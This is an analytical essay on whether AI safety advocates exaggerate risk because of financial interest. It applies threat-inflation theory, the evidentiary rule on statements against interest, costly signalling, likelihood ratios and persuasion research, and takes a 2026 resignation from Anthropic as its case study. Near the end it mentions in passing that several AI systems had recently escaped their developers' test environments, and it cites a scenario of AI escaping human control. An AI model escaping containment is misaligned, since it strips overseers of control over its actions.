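# When AI safety advocates urge restraint on those who pay them: what it shows about motive

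## The claim that money inflates warnings about AI

Many people who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, earn their living from AI. Some work at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Others work for non-profit groups that depend on donations. A common reply to their warnings, the interest explanation, is that people exaggerate the danger because they, or the employers, donors or investors who pay them, benefit from the alarm.

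The argument is several years old, but it became more prominent in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X and called for a pause in development. In the same weeks the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI described their own models as dangerous and asked for regulation. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, opened with the question of what they had to gain. President Trump dismissed such risks as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

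Coxon's request does not fit that suspicion well, since a pause would have hurt the company that had been paying him. It was a warning against interest, meaning one that would harm the speaker or the speaker's payer if people heeded it, or that harms the speaker to give. People mean different things by the interest explanation, and whether such warnings count against it depends on which version they hold.

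### Threat inflation in security politics

The idea of threat inflation comes from the study of national security. A short history of American scares from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, uses the definition by the scholars Jane Cramer and A. Trevor Thrall: "the attempt by elites to create concern for a threat" beyond the "scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". By that definition, calling a warning inflated requires an independent judgment of how large the danger is, and people disagree about how large the danger from AI is.

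The word "attempt" suggests a plan, but Benjamin Friedman, a defence analyst, defines threat inflation more broadly in a chapter for the Cato Institute. He describes it as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, and says it "need not involve lying". A speaker can describe the worst case and leave out its probability. Friedman imagines someone warning a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire about avalanches, and telling stories of avalanches that buried heliskiers in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may all be true, but the warning still misleads the skier because it omits how remote the danger is on that hill.

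A statement that AI "could" wipe out humanity also leaves out how likely that is. Some people who give this warning do estimate the probability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google in 2023, put it between 10% and 50%, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). An estimate can be wrong, but it gives listeners a specific claim to dispute.

Friedman thinks that American leaders often mislead the public on purpose, but his mechanism doesn't depend on that. It depends on who gains and who loses when a government responds to a danger. If the response is a new weapons programme, the few who gain are the military service that runs it, the contractor that builds it and the district that gets the factory. Each gains a great deal, so each has good reason to organise. Every taxpayer pays through slightly higher taxes or debt, but no single taxpayer loses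 enough to make it worth finding out whether the programme makes sense, let alone campaigning against it.

Learning what a foreign army is doing is also expensive, and those who can afford it are mostly government agencies and the analysts around them. The public therefore hears about the danger mainly from people who benefit when it takes the danger seriously. This creates a steady bias towards alarm without any plot. Friedman quotes the politician Les Aspin on the many separate decisions that "have the effect of a conspiracy without there ever being one".

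An episode from 1948 shows how these parts work together. The Truman administration wanted Congress to fund the coming Cold War, and General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Berlin, sent a cable warning that war in Europe could come with "dramatic suddenness". According to the Cato history, Clay admitted years later that his superiors had asked him for the cable, and nothing in Moscow's posture at the time pointed to such a war. The army stood to gain, each taxpayer's share of the cost was small, and few people outside the government could have checked the warning. Its wording was also careful, since war could have come suddenly. Soviet archives have since revealed no serious plans for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, but this evidence came decades too late to help Congress.

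The comparison with the arms industry carries over poorly to AI in one respect. Friedman observes that arms makers rarely sound the alarm themselves, being "too obviously biased to make compelling Cassandras", and leave it to officers, politicians and the experts they fund. In AI, the companies' own chief executives give the warnings.

How well this explanation fits also depends on which remedy the speaker wants. Friedman expects an aggressive response when benefits are concentrated and costs are diffuse, and "little response" when the reverse is true. A licensing scheme that only the largest labs can afford would benefit a few companies and spread the cost over customers and start-ups that never get going. If frontier training were halted, a handful of labs and their investors would bear the costs, while everyone would benefit a little from the lower chance of disaster. So the same reasoning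 that would explain why people exaggerate the danger to get licensing gives a reason to expect them to neglect it when the remedy is a halt.

Friedman adds a caveat that applies to both fields. People often act against their own interest, and incentives create tendencies, nothing stricter.

### Three versions of the claim about AI

The best-known version of the claim is that frontier labs spread alarm to sell products or to shape the rules. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that alarmism "functions as sophisticated marketing hype", because anyone who says a technology can destroy civilisation is also vouching for its power and therefore its market value. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes a more elaborate argument about "deep hype", meaning promises set so far in the future that nobody can check them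 now. It argues that such promises keep attention and venture capital flowing, and that existential danger is among the uncertainties that feed the hype.

The usual spokesman for the regulatory half of the claim is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain. Luccioni and LaCroix argue more cautiously that licences, computing thresholds and compliance costs may favour established labs over small developers and open-source rivals, depending on how governments design the rules.

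The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) had already made a more interesting version of the charge in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He divided the people calling for AI rules into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the regulation. In the passage that SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted, he calls the Baptists "naive ideologues" and says the Bootleggers usually win, coming away with "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel". He assumes that some campaigners are sincere, so showing that a particular one is sincere doesn't refute his argument as long as someone else profits.

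Some critics say the companies also benefit because the warnings distract people. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction pushes aside risks that exist today, such as the use of AI in war. Alexander lists all of these explanations, says regulatory capture is the most popular, and calls every one of them "clearly false".

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that alarm about AI brings in money. Funding for generative AI had nearly octupled from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and thought a simpler explanation more likely, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the spread of the technology then caused the worry. Their argument rests on a lack of evidence, not on a measurement of how alarm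 affects funding. It also doesn't address the claim that labs raise alarm in the hope of convenient regulation, which could be true even if alarm raised no money.

In a second version of the claim, the motive lies with the advocacy groups rather than the labs, because the groups need danger to raise money. Sacks calls this the "Doomer Industrial Complex", after the military-industrial complex that Friedman writes about. Friedman argues that defence analysts at think tanks "need a sense of danger to be relevant", because without it Congress and the media stop inviting them. They also avoid saying what might offend a sponsor, including one they hope to have one day. He expects this to make them selective in what they say more than dishonest. An AI safety group with grants to renew is in a similar position.

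Wang (2026) makes a related accusation in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student paper *The Stanford Review*. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" by members of the effective altruism movement to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The movement tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and its donors have supported work on AI risk for years. Wang's evidence is a chain of jobs, gifts and grants. For example, Guidelight AI Standards gave organisational support to an open letter by lab employees in July 2026. Page Hedley, one of its leaders, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.

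Links like these show who has worked with whom and where money came from, but not that anyone overstated a danger. Evidence of that would include the groups' estimates rising when their income depended on it, or differing from those of equally informed people with other sources of income. Wang also describes a drive for influence more than for grants, which is a somewhat different motive from the one in Friedman's reasoning.

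In the remaining version of the claim, the bias comes from donors choosing to fund people who already believe in the danger, and nobody needs to be dishonest. Greenwood (2026) makes the point by satire in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. The country Greenwood imagines ignores its aviation safety experts and spends its money on recent graduates and drone bloggers, who think hard about the possibility, "which they all believe is high", that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people.

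Friedman finds the same pattern among defence experts, and remarks that environmental analysts are usually environmentalists. In AI, the selection may extend to the labs too. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, notes that effective altruists, and the related groups of "rationalists" and "long-termists", are "simultaneously ubiquitous" among those who build AI and those who warn about it. If that is right, agreement among many speakers is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because people whom donors and employers chose partly for a belief are not independent witnesses to its truth.

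### How labs and donors pay the speakers

To test any of this one has to know who the payer is, and that can be surprisingly hard to say.

A lab employee typically receives a salary and shares. The company promises the shares at the start, and they vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments over some years. Someone who leaves early loses the unvested shares but normally keeps the vested ones. While the company remains unlisted, the owner may be able to sell vested shares only when the company permits it. Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity, and that Daniel Kokotajlo put $2 million at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it.

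Salary and shares give a speaker different incentives, because a salary ends with the job, while shares that a former employee keeps still rise and fall with the company. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for stock market listings when the warnings of September 2026 came out. A researcher who resigns in protest may therefore have given up a great deal and still have a large financial stake in the company. Those remaining shares lose value if the warning slows the company down, but gain value if alarm really works as advertising.

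Advocates at non-profit groups have no shares in their employer. Their salaries come from grants and gifts, which donors can decline to renew. Some groups rely mostly on one donor. According to Wang, the Forecasting Research Institute gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A donor may also own shares in a frontier lab, in which case the grant comes partly from wealth that grows with the lab.

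A lab can even be the donor. Wang reports that Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, an advocacy organisation that supplies most of the money for Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political action committee. In such arrangements, the people who approve the donations may want to hear about danger even though the wealth they draw on depends on AI doing well.

### What each version predicts

If a lab's employees and executives spread alarm to raise the company's value, as the company version claims, we would not expect them to urge real restraint on the lab. They could say that its models are frighteningly powerful, or ask for licences that rivals will struggle to obtain, but they would not ask it to stop training its best models. A defender of this version could argue that the company would gain from the restraint itself, for instance because competitors would have to stop as well. Without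 that extra argument, the company version is the easiest of the three to refute. It also covers only people whom the labs pay, so it does not apply to campaigners who have never taken their money.

The fundraising version of the claim is consistent with safety groups calling for restraint. A group whose donors fear AI loses nothing by telling the labs to stop, and may well attract more gifts by doing so. This holds even if a donor owns lab shares and would lose money in a halt, because the group's own interest is in its next grant, which depends on what the donor wants to hear. Evidence against this version would be a safety group telling its supporters that the danger has shrunk and that they might give their money elsewhere, because a group funded by people's alarm would then be speaking against its own interest.

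The selection version of the claim is compatible with advocates urging restraint on their funders or not. People who already believed in the danger will keep warning about it, even when that hurts whoever pays them. Some will call for a halt, while others with the same fear will conclude that careful people ought to be inside the labs. Because this version assumes that advocates are sincere, proof of their sincerity doesn't count against it, which makes it a natural fallback for a critic embarrassed by the cases.

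Critics can easily slide from one version of the claim to another. A critic may begin by saying that a lab stokes fear to raise its share price. When someone points to an employee who gave up shares in order to protest, the critic may answer that the lab hired true believers in the first place. That answer may be correct, but it is a different claim, and it abandons the charge that the employee spoke for money.

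### Motive and truth

Each version of the interest explanation is about why people speak. Whether AI is dangerous depends on what the systems can do and how well anyone can control them, and those facts are the same whoever describes them. A locksmith who says that a customer's front door is easy to force will profit if the customer believes it, but the door may still be easy to force, so it is sensible to check the lock.

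A bad motive does affect how much weight the speaker's word deserves. If a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of some disaster, and then hears a warning from someone who would have given it whether or not the danger was real, the listener should stay at 10%, because the warning carries no information. Going down to zero would be a mistake, because a witness's unreliability is no evidence that the testimony is false. Critics who expose a funding link and conclude that the danger is imaginary have made that mistake.

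Some critics of AI safety advocates also have a financial interest in the debate. Andreessen's venture capital firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts from the weeks around Coxon's resignation and traced much of the attack on safety advocates to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. Johnston accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too, but concludes that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much". A financial interest can't be enough to make a statement false, because then "AI is dangerous" and "AI is not dangerous" would both be false.

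It is better to check the argument itself where possible. Risto Uuk, who helped produce the finding that extinction talk did not demonstrably drive investment, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Readers therefore have reason to check the reasoning carefully, and they can, because the investment figures and the launch of ChatGPT are public.

Outsiders often cannot check the evidence behind a warning about AI, because the labs know things about their unreleased models that they keep private, much as the army did about Soviet forces in 1948. Outsiders then have to rely on the word of people who have seen the systems, so it matters a good deal what those people stood to gain or lose by speaking.

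## The case that warning against one's payer refutes the interest explanation

If the company version of the interest explanation were right, nobody paid by a lab would urge real restraint on it. Several people have done so, and some have resigned and lost shares in the process. This suggests that they spoke for some reason other than money.

This inference is much older than AI. American courts include it in their rules of evidence, and the limits they place on it are as useful here as the rule.

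### Statements against interest in court

American courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that it is true, because the speaker may have lied, misremembered or seen things wrongly, and the other side cannot cross-examine an absent witness. Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for certain statements that damage the speaker, if the speaker is unavailable to testify. The damage must be so great that a reasonable person would have made the statement "only if the person believed it to be true". A report by the New Jersey Courts quotes the assumption behind the federal rule, that people don't make statements that damage themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true".

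The only interests that count are money and property, a legal claim that the speaker would lose, and exposure to a lawsuit or prosecution. An engineer's loss of shares by speaking therefore counts, but the loss of colleagues' good opinion does not, however much it hurts. The speaker's position when speaking also matters. If a researcher sells every share in a lab on Monday and denounces the lab on Tuesday, the denunciation puts no shares at risk.

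Passing this test only allows the jury to hear a statement, and jurors can still disbelieve it. In a criminal case, if the statement exposes the speaker to prosecution, other circumstances must also clearly show that it is trustworthy. Under a recent amendment, federal judges must weigh all the circumstances surrounding such a statement, including evidence that undermines it. A notice on the Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* proposed the same change for that state in 2026.

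A damaging remark is usually part of a longer confession, and in *Williamson v. United States* (1994) the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how much of such a confession should get the extra trust. A deputy sheriff had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car, and Harris told a federal drug agent that he was carrying it for a man named Fredel Williamson. Harris later refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the judge let the agent repeat what Harris had said, and Williamson was convicted. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment and sent the case back.

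Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the exception covers only remarks that are individually damaging to the speaker. Harris hurt himself when he admitted knowing about the cocaine, because he gave up his only possible defence. Naming Williamson as the owner did him little harm and might have helped him, since courts often give shorter sentences to minor offenders who help to catch major ones. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," O'Connor wrote. Harris had done so in his first account, which included a Cuban supplier, a note and a delivery to a dumpster, all of which he withdrew later the same day.

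Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three colleagues thought none of the confession was trustworthy. The police had caught Harris with the drugs, so denying everything would have done him little good and confessing did him almost no further harm. Justice Anthony Kennedy would have admitted neutral remarks that surround a damaging one, but excluded an entire confession if the speaker had a strong motive to win favourable treatment from the authorities.

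All three opinions can help readers assess a warning about AI. The head of a lab might say that advanced AI could kill everyone, that her own company is more careful than its rivals, and that the government should license labs. Under O'Connor's test, none of these statements earns her extra trust. The remark about her company flatters it, a licence may keep competitors out, and the talk of extinction might frighten customers or impress investors. If she also says that the government should make her company stop training larger models, that statement deserves more weight than the rest because it could seriously harm her interests.

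An engineer who resigns and calls for a halt has also made a statement that damages his own interests, at least while he still holds shares. He may add that a rival lab is worse, or that the institute he is about to join has the best plan. Those additions don't damage his interests, even though they accompany a statement that does. Ginsburg's objection would apply if the company had been about to dismiss him anyway, and Kennedy's if he hoped to please a new employer.

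### Costly signals and biased advisers

Economists reach a similar conclusion using the idea of a costly signal, an act that informs others because someone who did not mean it would lose too much by doing it. Suppose that resigning publicly costs a researcher $2 million in shares and brings in $500,000 in speaking fees and other rewards. A researcher who cares only about money stays, because leaving would mean a net loss of $1.5 million. One who would pay more than that to reduce the danger leaves. Anyone who knows these figures can therefore tell the two apart by whether they resign.

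If the rewards come to $3 million, both the sincere and the insincere person resign, so resigning no longer distinguishes them. The size of a sacrifice therefore proves little until one knows what the person received in return. For the same reason, the argument needs a loss that an insincere person would find hard to recover.

People who speak against their known leanings deserve attention for another reason, which holds even if they lose nothing by speaking. In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert published a model of political advice in which a perfectly rational decision maker may do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the harm a policy could do in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

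A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A minister must decide whether to finish a railway. Its value could be anywhere from −100 to +100, with every value equally likely, and cancelling it would cost 60 in penalties. An impartial engineer advises against finishing it whenever its value is below zero. A "no" means that the railway is worth −50 on average, which is still better than losing 60 by cancelling, so the minister finishes it anyway. She would also finish it after a "yes", so she gains nothing by asking.

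Now suppose the minister asks a railway enthusiast, who recommends every line worth more than −60. If he says no, the railway is worth −80 on average, and the minister should cancel it. His approval is less informative than the engineer's, because it implies an average value of only +20, while hers implies +50. But only his advice can change the decision. So a sensible person may prefer to consult advisers who share her leanings, though this habit usually looks like prejudice.

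A government that expects to lose a lot by restraining AI is in the minister's position. Its officials learn little from a lifelong critic of the technology industry who calls for a halt, because the critic would probably have objected anyway. They learn more from an engineer who joined a lab out of enthusiasm, stood to get rich with it, and now wants it to stop.

All this depends on knowing which way the adviser leans, which is unclear for safety researchers at AI companies. Their salaries and shares give them a reason to reassure the public, but many took the job because they already feared advanced AI, so one would expect them to warn about it. By Calvert's reasoning, defectors deserve the most weight if they had no such fears when they were hired. A believer's resignation can still be a costly signal of sincerity, but it is less surprising.

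### The argument as likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a resignation supports one explanation over another. It is the probability of the resignation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab has been warning about AI, and a listener considers three explanations: the warnings serve the payer's interest, the researcher believes them, or the researcher wants status among people who admire such warnings. The researcher then resigns publicly and gives up a lot by doing so. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

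| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a costly public resignation | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer's interest | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| Belief | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.54 |
| Status | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.29 |

The listener multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a resignation under that explanation, then divides each of the three products by their total, 0.028. The last column shows the results, which sum to slightly over 1 because of rounding.

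The resignation is five times as likely from a believer as from someone serving the payer, and four times as likely from a status seeker. Payer's interest therefore falls from the most probable explanation to the least probable. Belief and status both become more probable, but the ratio between them changes little, because the resignation is only 1.25 times as likely from a believer as from a status seeker. The listener first thought belief one and a half times as probable as status, and now thinks it nearly twice as probable. The resignation gives the listener good reason to doubt that the researcher is a mouthpiece for his employer, but much less help in telling whether he is sincere or seeking status.

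The result is sensitive to the small number in the first row. If the researcher had already sold his shares and had a well-paid job waiting, a person moved by money might resign almost as readily as a status seeker. Raising that chance from 0.01 to 0.04 gives payer's interest a probability of 0.47, which still makes it the most probable explanation. Most of the real disagreement about individual cases is about this number, which depends on facts about contracts and shares.

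The result also depends on how sure one was beforehand. A sceptic who starts out 90% sure that the payer's interest explains the warnings, and divides the rest between belief and status in the same proportion as before, ends at 66% after one resignation. That is a large change for a single event, but "refutes" is too strong a word for it.

In this example 95% of sincere believers stay in their jobs, so a listener who learns only that the researcher has *not* resigned should raise the probability of the payer's-interest explanation only from 0.5 to about 0.51. Critics sometimes ask why people who think AI could kill everyone keep working at AI companies. Their reasons may be discreditable, but on these figures we can infer very little about what they believe from their staying.

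The calculation also concerns only the person who resigned. If each employee had a 0.01 chance of making a costly resignation, a lab with 2,000 employees who all served its interest would still produce about 20 of them. Judging a whole company's motives requires comparing the rate at which people leave in protest with the rate expected if they did not believe the warnings. A few famous resignations do not provide that comparison, and they cannot clear the colleagues who stayed, or the chief executive, of acting from interest.

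### How audiences respond

Psychologists have tested whether listeners more readily believe people who argue against their own interest. In a 1966 study by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly. The chapter attributes the result to people's trust in those who seem to have nothing to gain.

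*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at what listeners were thinking. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The researchers varied whether he had worked with industry or with environmental groups, and whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and people whose businesses depended on tourism.

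Each change produced a different kind of distrust. When the lawyer told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants suspected a "reporting bias," meaning that he might be hiding his real opinion, and rated him as insincere. When he had a background in environmental groups, they suspected a "knowledge bias," meaning that his past had given him a distorted picture of the facts. They rated him as sincere but still found him less persuasive than a lawyer from industry who made the same speech.

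A resignation from an AI lab is good at removing the first suspicion. Employees have an obvious reason to protect their company, so one who publicly attacks it is unlikely to be hiding a milder opinion. But if he spent years before the job among people who expected AI to be catastrophic, a listener can believe his resignation letter is entirely sincere and still suspect a knowledge bias. This is the selection version of the interest explanation, and the participants in the river experiment seem to have applied it without being taught to.

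Wood then repeated the test on a different topic with 288 students. They read an interview with a fictional student, Jim H., who was strongly for or against free speech, and then a second interview in which he argued about restricting pornography on campus. Readers judged him less biased and more objective when his second position went against his first, but equally sincere either way. The effect on their own opinions was weak, and Wood reports its direction inconsistently. In the discussion section of the thesis, the unexpected position is said to have persuaded more, but a sentence in the results says the opposite. The study is therefore better evidence about how people judge a speaker's bias than about how much the speaker persuades them.

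Wood also found that readers remembered fewer of Jim H.'s arguments when he had taken the unexpected side. She thinks they had found a quick reason to trust him and so paid less attention to what he said. Eagly and Chaiken had earlier found the reverse with topics that mattered more to the students, such as their job prospects. If Wood is right about topics that feel remote, listeners may scrutinize a warning against interest too little just when they have the least knowledge to check it with.

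A speaker's bias matters more when the speaker is an expert. *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) reports five experiments in which people estimated the value of used cars after hearing from someone who had examined them. The source might be a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral, and might know a lot or a little about cars. People corrected for friendship, and the correction had a larger effect on their estimates when the source was an expert. In the proposed model, bias shifts the figure that a listener takes from the source, and an expert's figure gets more weight, so the shift does too.

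By that logic, if a mechanic who is friends with the seller values a car at only $3,000, the buyer should suspect that it is worth even less. Likewise, if a lab scientist whose job gives him reasons to play down the risk of disaster puts it at 10%, listeners should adopt a higher estimate. But they should adjust his figure upward only if they are confident about the direction of his bias.

Politics offers more realistic tests, with party loyalty in place of payment. The political scientists Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling showed 1,610 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, edited news reports about domestic spying and the Iraq war, labelled as either CNN or Fox. In the reports, members of Congress from one party or the other praised or criticised President George W. Bush. Afterwards the students said whether they approved of his handling of national security. Statements that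 hurt the speaker's own party moved opinion more than statements that helped it. A message could also be more credible when it appeared on a network that viewers thought hostile to it.

Democrats had praised Bush so rarely that the researchers had to take remarks by a Republican senator, Charles Grassley, and attribute them to a Democrat, Herb Kohl. The experiment was also limited because only about 10% of the Democratic students approved of Bush's record on national security to begin with, which left little room for criticism to lower their opinion.

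Howell and Kriner (2007) compared more than 5,000 congressional speeches about the Iraq war with trends in public support for it, and ran three experiments within a national survey. They found that politicians' appeals had most influence when listeners trusted the source as like-minded, or when the appeal plainly conflicted with the speaker's own interests. Conversely, Robison found in three survey experiments (*Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*) that a party had less influence on its own supporters once they learned that lobbyists and campaign donors had shaped its position. So critics who point to the funding of AI safety groups have an effective argument, whether or not it is fair.

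In most of these studies, audiences put more trust in speakers who appeared to go against their own interest. A shrewd speaker might therefore cultivate that appearance. The studies measured what people believed, not whether the speakers who gained trust had told the truth more often.

The examples that reach an audience are also likely to be unrepresentative. Groeling and Baum (2009), in *Journalists’ Incentives and Media Coverage of Elite Foreign Policy Evaluations*, found that American evening news heavily over-represented criticism of presidents by members of their own party and under-represented support. Conflict within a party makes a good story, as does conflict within an AI company. An engineer who is content with his employer's safety work is unlikely to make the news by saying so. Readers who judge opinion inside the labs by the resignations they hear about are therefore likely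 to overestimate the dissent.

### What technology executives said

In 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely proposed a test that avoids this problem by starting from a fixed list of people and checking what each has said. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served the interests of the big technology companies, their leaders should be among the keenest to spread it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms. Lovely looked through the public statements of the industry's leaders and found that Elon Musk was the only person then running a big technology firm who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence.

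Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals people in all areas. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the fear "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, so it has perhaps gained more from the boom than any other company.

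There were partial exceptions. Sundar Pichai of Google said on television in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology it was developing. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed a public statement that year ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bill Gates signed it too, but he had held no formal role at Microsoft since 2020.

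The executives' reported private conduct also counts against the interest explanation. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world with their sudden push into AI. If he had expected to profit from the alarm, he would have had no reason to ask for less of it. When California considered Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, a first attempt at binding safety rules for AI developers in the United States, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it. This weakens the theory that the industry spreads fear in order to be regulated, although a company may want one kind of rule and fight another.

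A critic could answer with Friedman's remark about arms makers, who profit from fear and leave others to spread it. If the technology giants were doing the same, one would expect them to keep quiet. Several went further and called the fear silly, which would be strange if they benefited from it.

The test is much weaker against the narrower claim that alarm benefits only some companies. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whom most critics have in mind, had all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Alarm might help a small company that sells itself as the careful one and hurt a large company that sells chips or advertising. Self-interest would then explain the pattern Lovely found. But the same pattern would appear if people who took the danger seriously were more likely to found such labs, so the contrast between the labs and the larger companies doesn't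 show which explanation is right.

Changes over time are more informative. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. The following month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a long essay on how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely concluded that as their companies grew, investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation had made voicing alarm a burden for both men. If so, a warning from either of them would by then have gone against his own interest.

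Both men began sounding the alarm again in the autumn of 2026, with their companies' stock market listings still to come. The timing is evidence against the interest explanation if alarm frightens investors, but it fits that explanation well if alarm advertises the product. Lovely's list dates from 2024, so it cannot settle which effect alarm has.

The history of OpenAI also supports a more cynical reading. It began as a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely, and in 2015 fear of the technology may have helped it attract donors and researchers who would not have joined an ordinary start-up. Once ChatGPT was bringing in customers and investors, reassurance was more profitable. On this view, Altman raised the alarm only while it was useful. Lovely largely accepts that this is possible, and thinks OpenAI has gained more than anyone from the attention, but guesses that Altman believed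 what he said in 2015.

Altman's case is slightly stronger because he published his warning nearly a year before OpenAI formally existed, but by June 2015 he was already working on founding it. In any case, no one has identified anything he lost by giving his early warnings, so they never qualified for the extra trust given to statements against interest. His requests for regulation in 2026 might qualify in part. Under O'Connor's test, that would depend on whether the rules he asked for would stop OpenAI from doing something it wanted to do.

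## The reply that status, career and mission repay the loss

In the illustrative calculation above, a costly resignation made it unlikely that a researcher was speaking for his payer, but it gave little indication of whether he was motivated by belief or a wish for status. Critics of AI safety advocates grant that someone who walks away from shares has lost money, but answer that he may have gained an audience, the respect of people he admires or a more interesting career. A related answer is that he had joined a cause long before he took the job, and that his resignation served it.

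Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic is a good case for testing both answers, because journalists closely followed what happened to him afterwards and one critic, Ben Goertzel, has set out the argument from mission at length.

### What Coxon gained by leaving

Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday, 8 September 2026. By the next evening the post had over 115 million views, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios. He also had a Wikipedia article by then, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He gave interviews to TIME and *Wired*. On Fox News Radio, Markey (2026), in *One on One*, presented him as a builder of the technology who was now warning about it.

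A week after resigning, Coxon was due to speak at a "Pro-Human Assembly" whose other speakers included Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Future of Life Institute organised the event. On the day it was held, Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credited Coxon's resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. Coxon was also due to testify in October at a hearing on AI in New York City, according to Reuters' *Former Anthropic researcher Coxon to testify at New York City AI hearing* (2026).

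The attention may also lead to work. Coxon told *Wired* that he might next produce "independent commentary" like "AI 2027", a much-discussed scenario of how AI could escape human control. Failing that, he might join an auditing body or a third-party regulator. Gizmodo remarked that he would certainly have more choices than he had the week before.

People often accept less money for more recognition, for instance in universities and the arts, so the status account is plausible. But Coxon could only have been motivated by the recognition he expected, and the recognition he received is a poor guide to that. Gizmodo was astonished by the size of the reaction, because the message was not new. The journalist Robert Wright had just published a book similar in tone. When *Wired* asked Coxon why his statement had drawn so much attention, he attributed it to timing, since several AI systems had recently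 escaped from the closed environments where their developers test them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving costs a researcher $2 million and that fame on this scale would be worth $5 million to him. If he cares only about his own rewards, he should leave only if he thinks his chance of fame is above 40%, because 40% of $5 million is $2 million. Few people who post a resignation letter could reasonably expect a chance that high. Coxon had better odds than most, because he had given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted and so knew that at least one national newspaper was interested.

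A status seeker would also have had a reason to wait. Coxon left two months before his shares vested, and by staying he could have kept them and published much the same letter. This is probably the best evidence against the status account in his case. It isn't decisive, because the security incidents might have faded from the news by November and the sacrifice became part of the story. The Axios interview's headline was about his lost equity. If audiences admire people who give up shares, doing so is one way to gain status, which makes the sacrifice a weaker costly signal.

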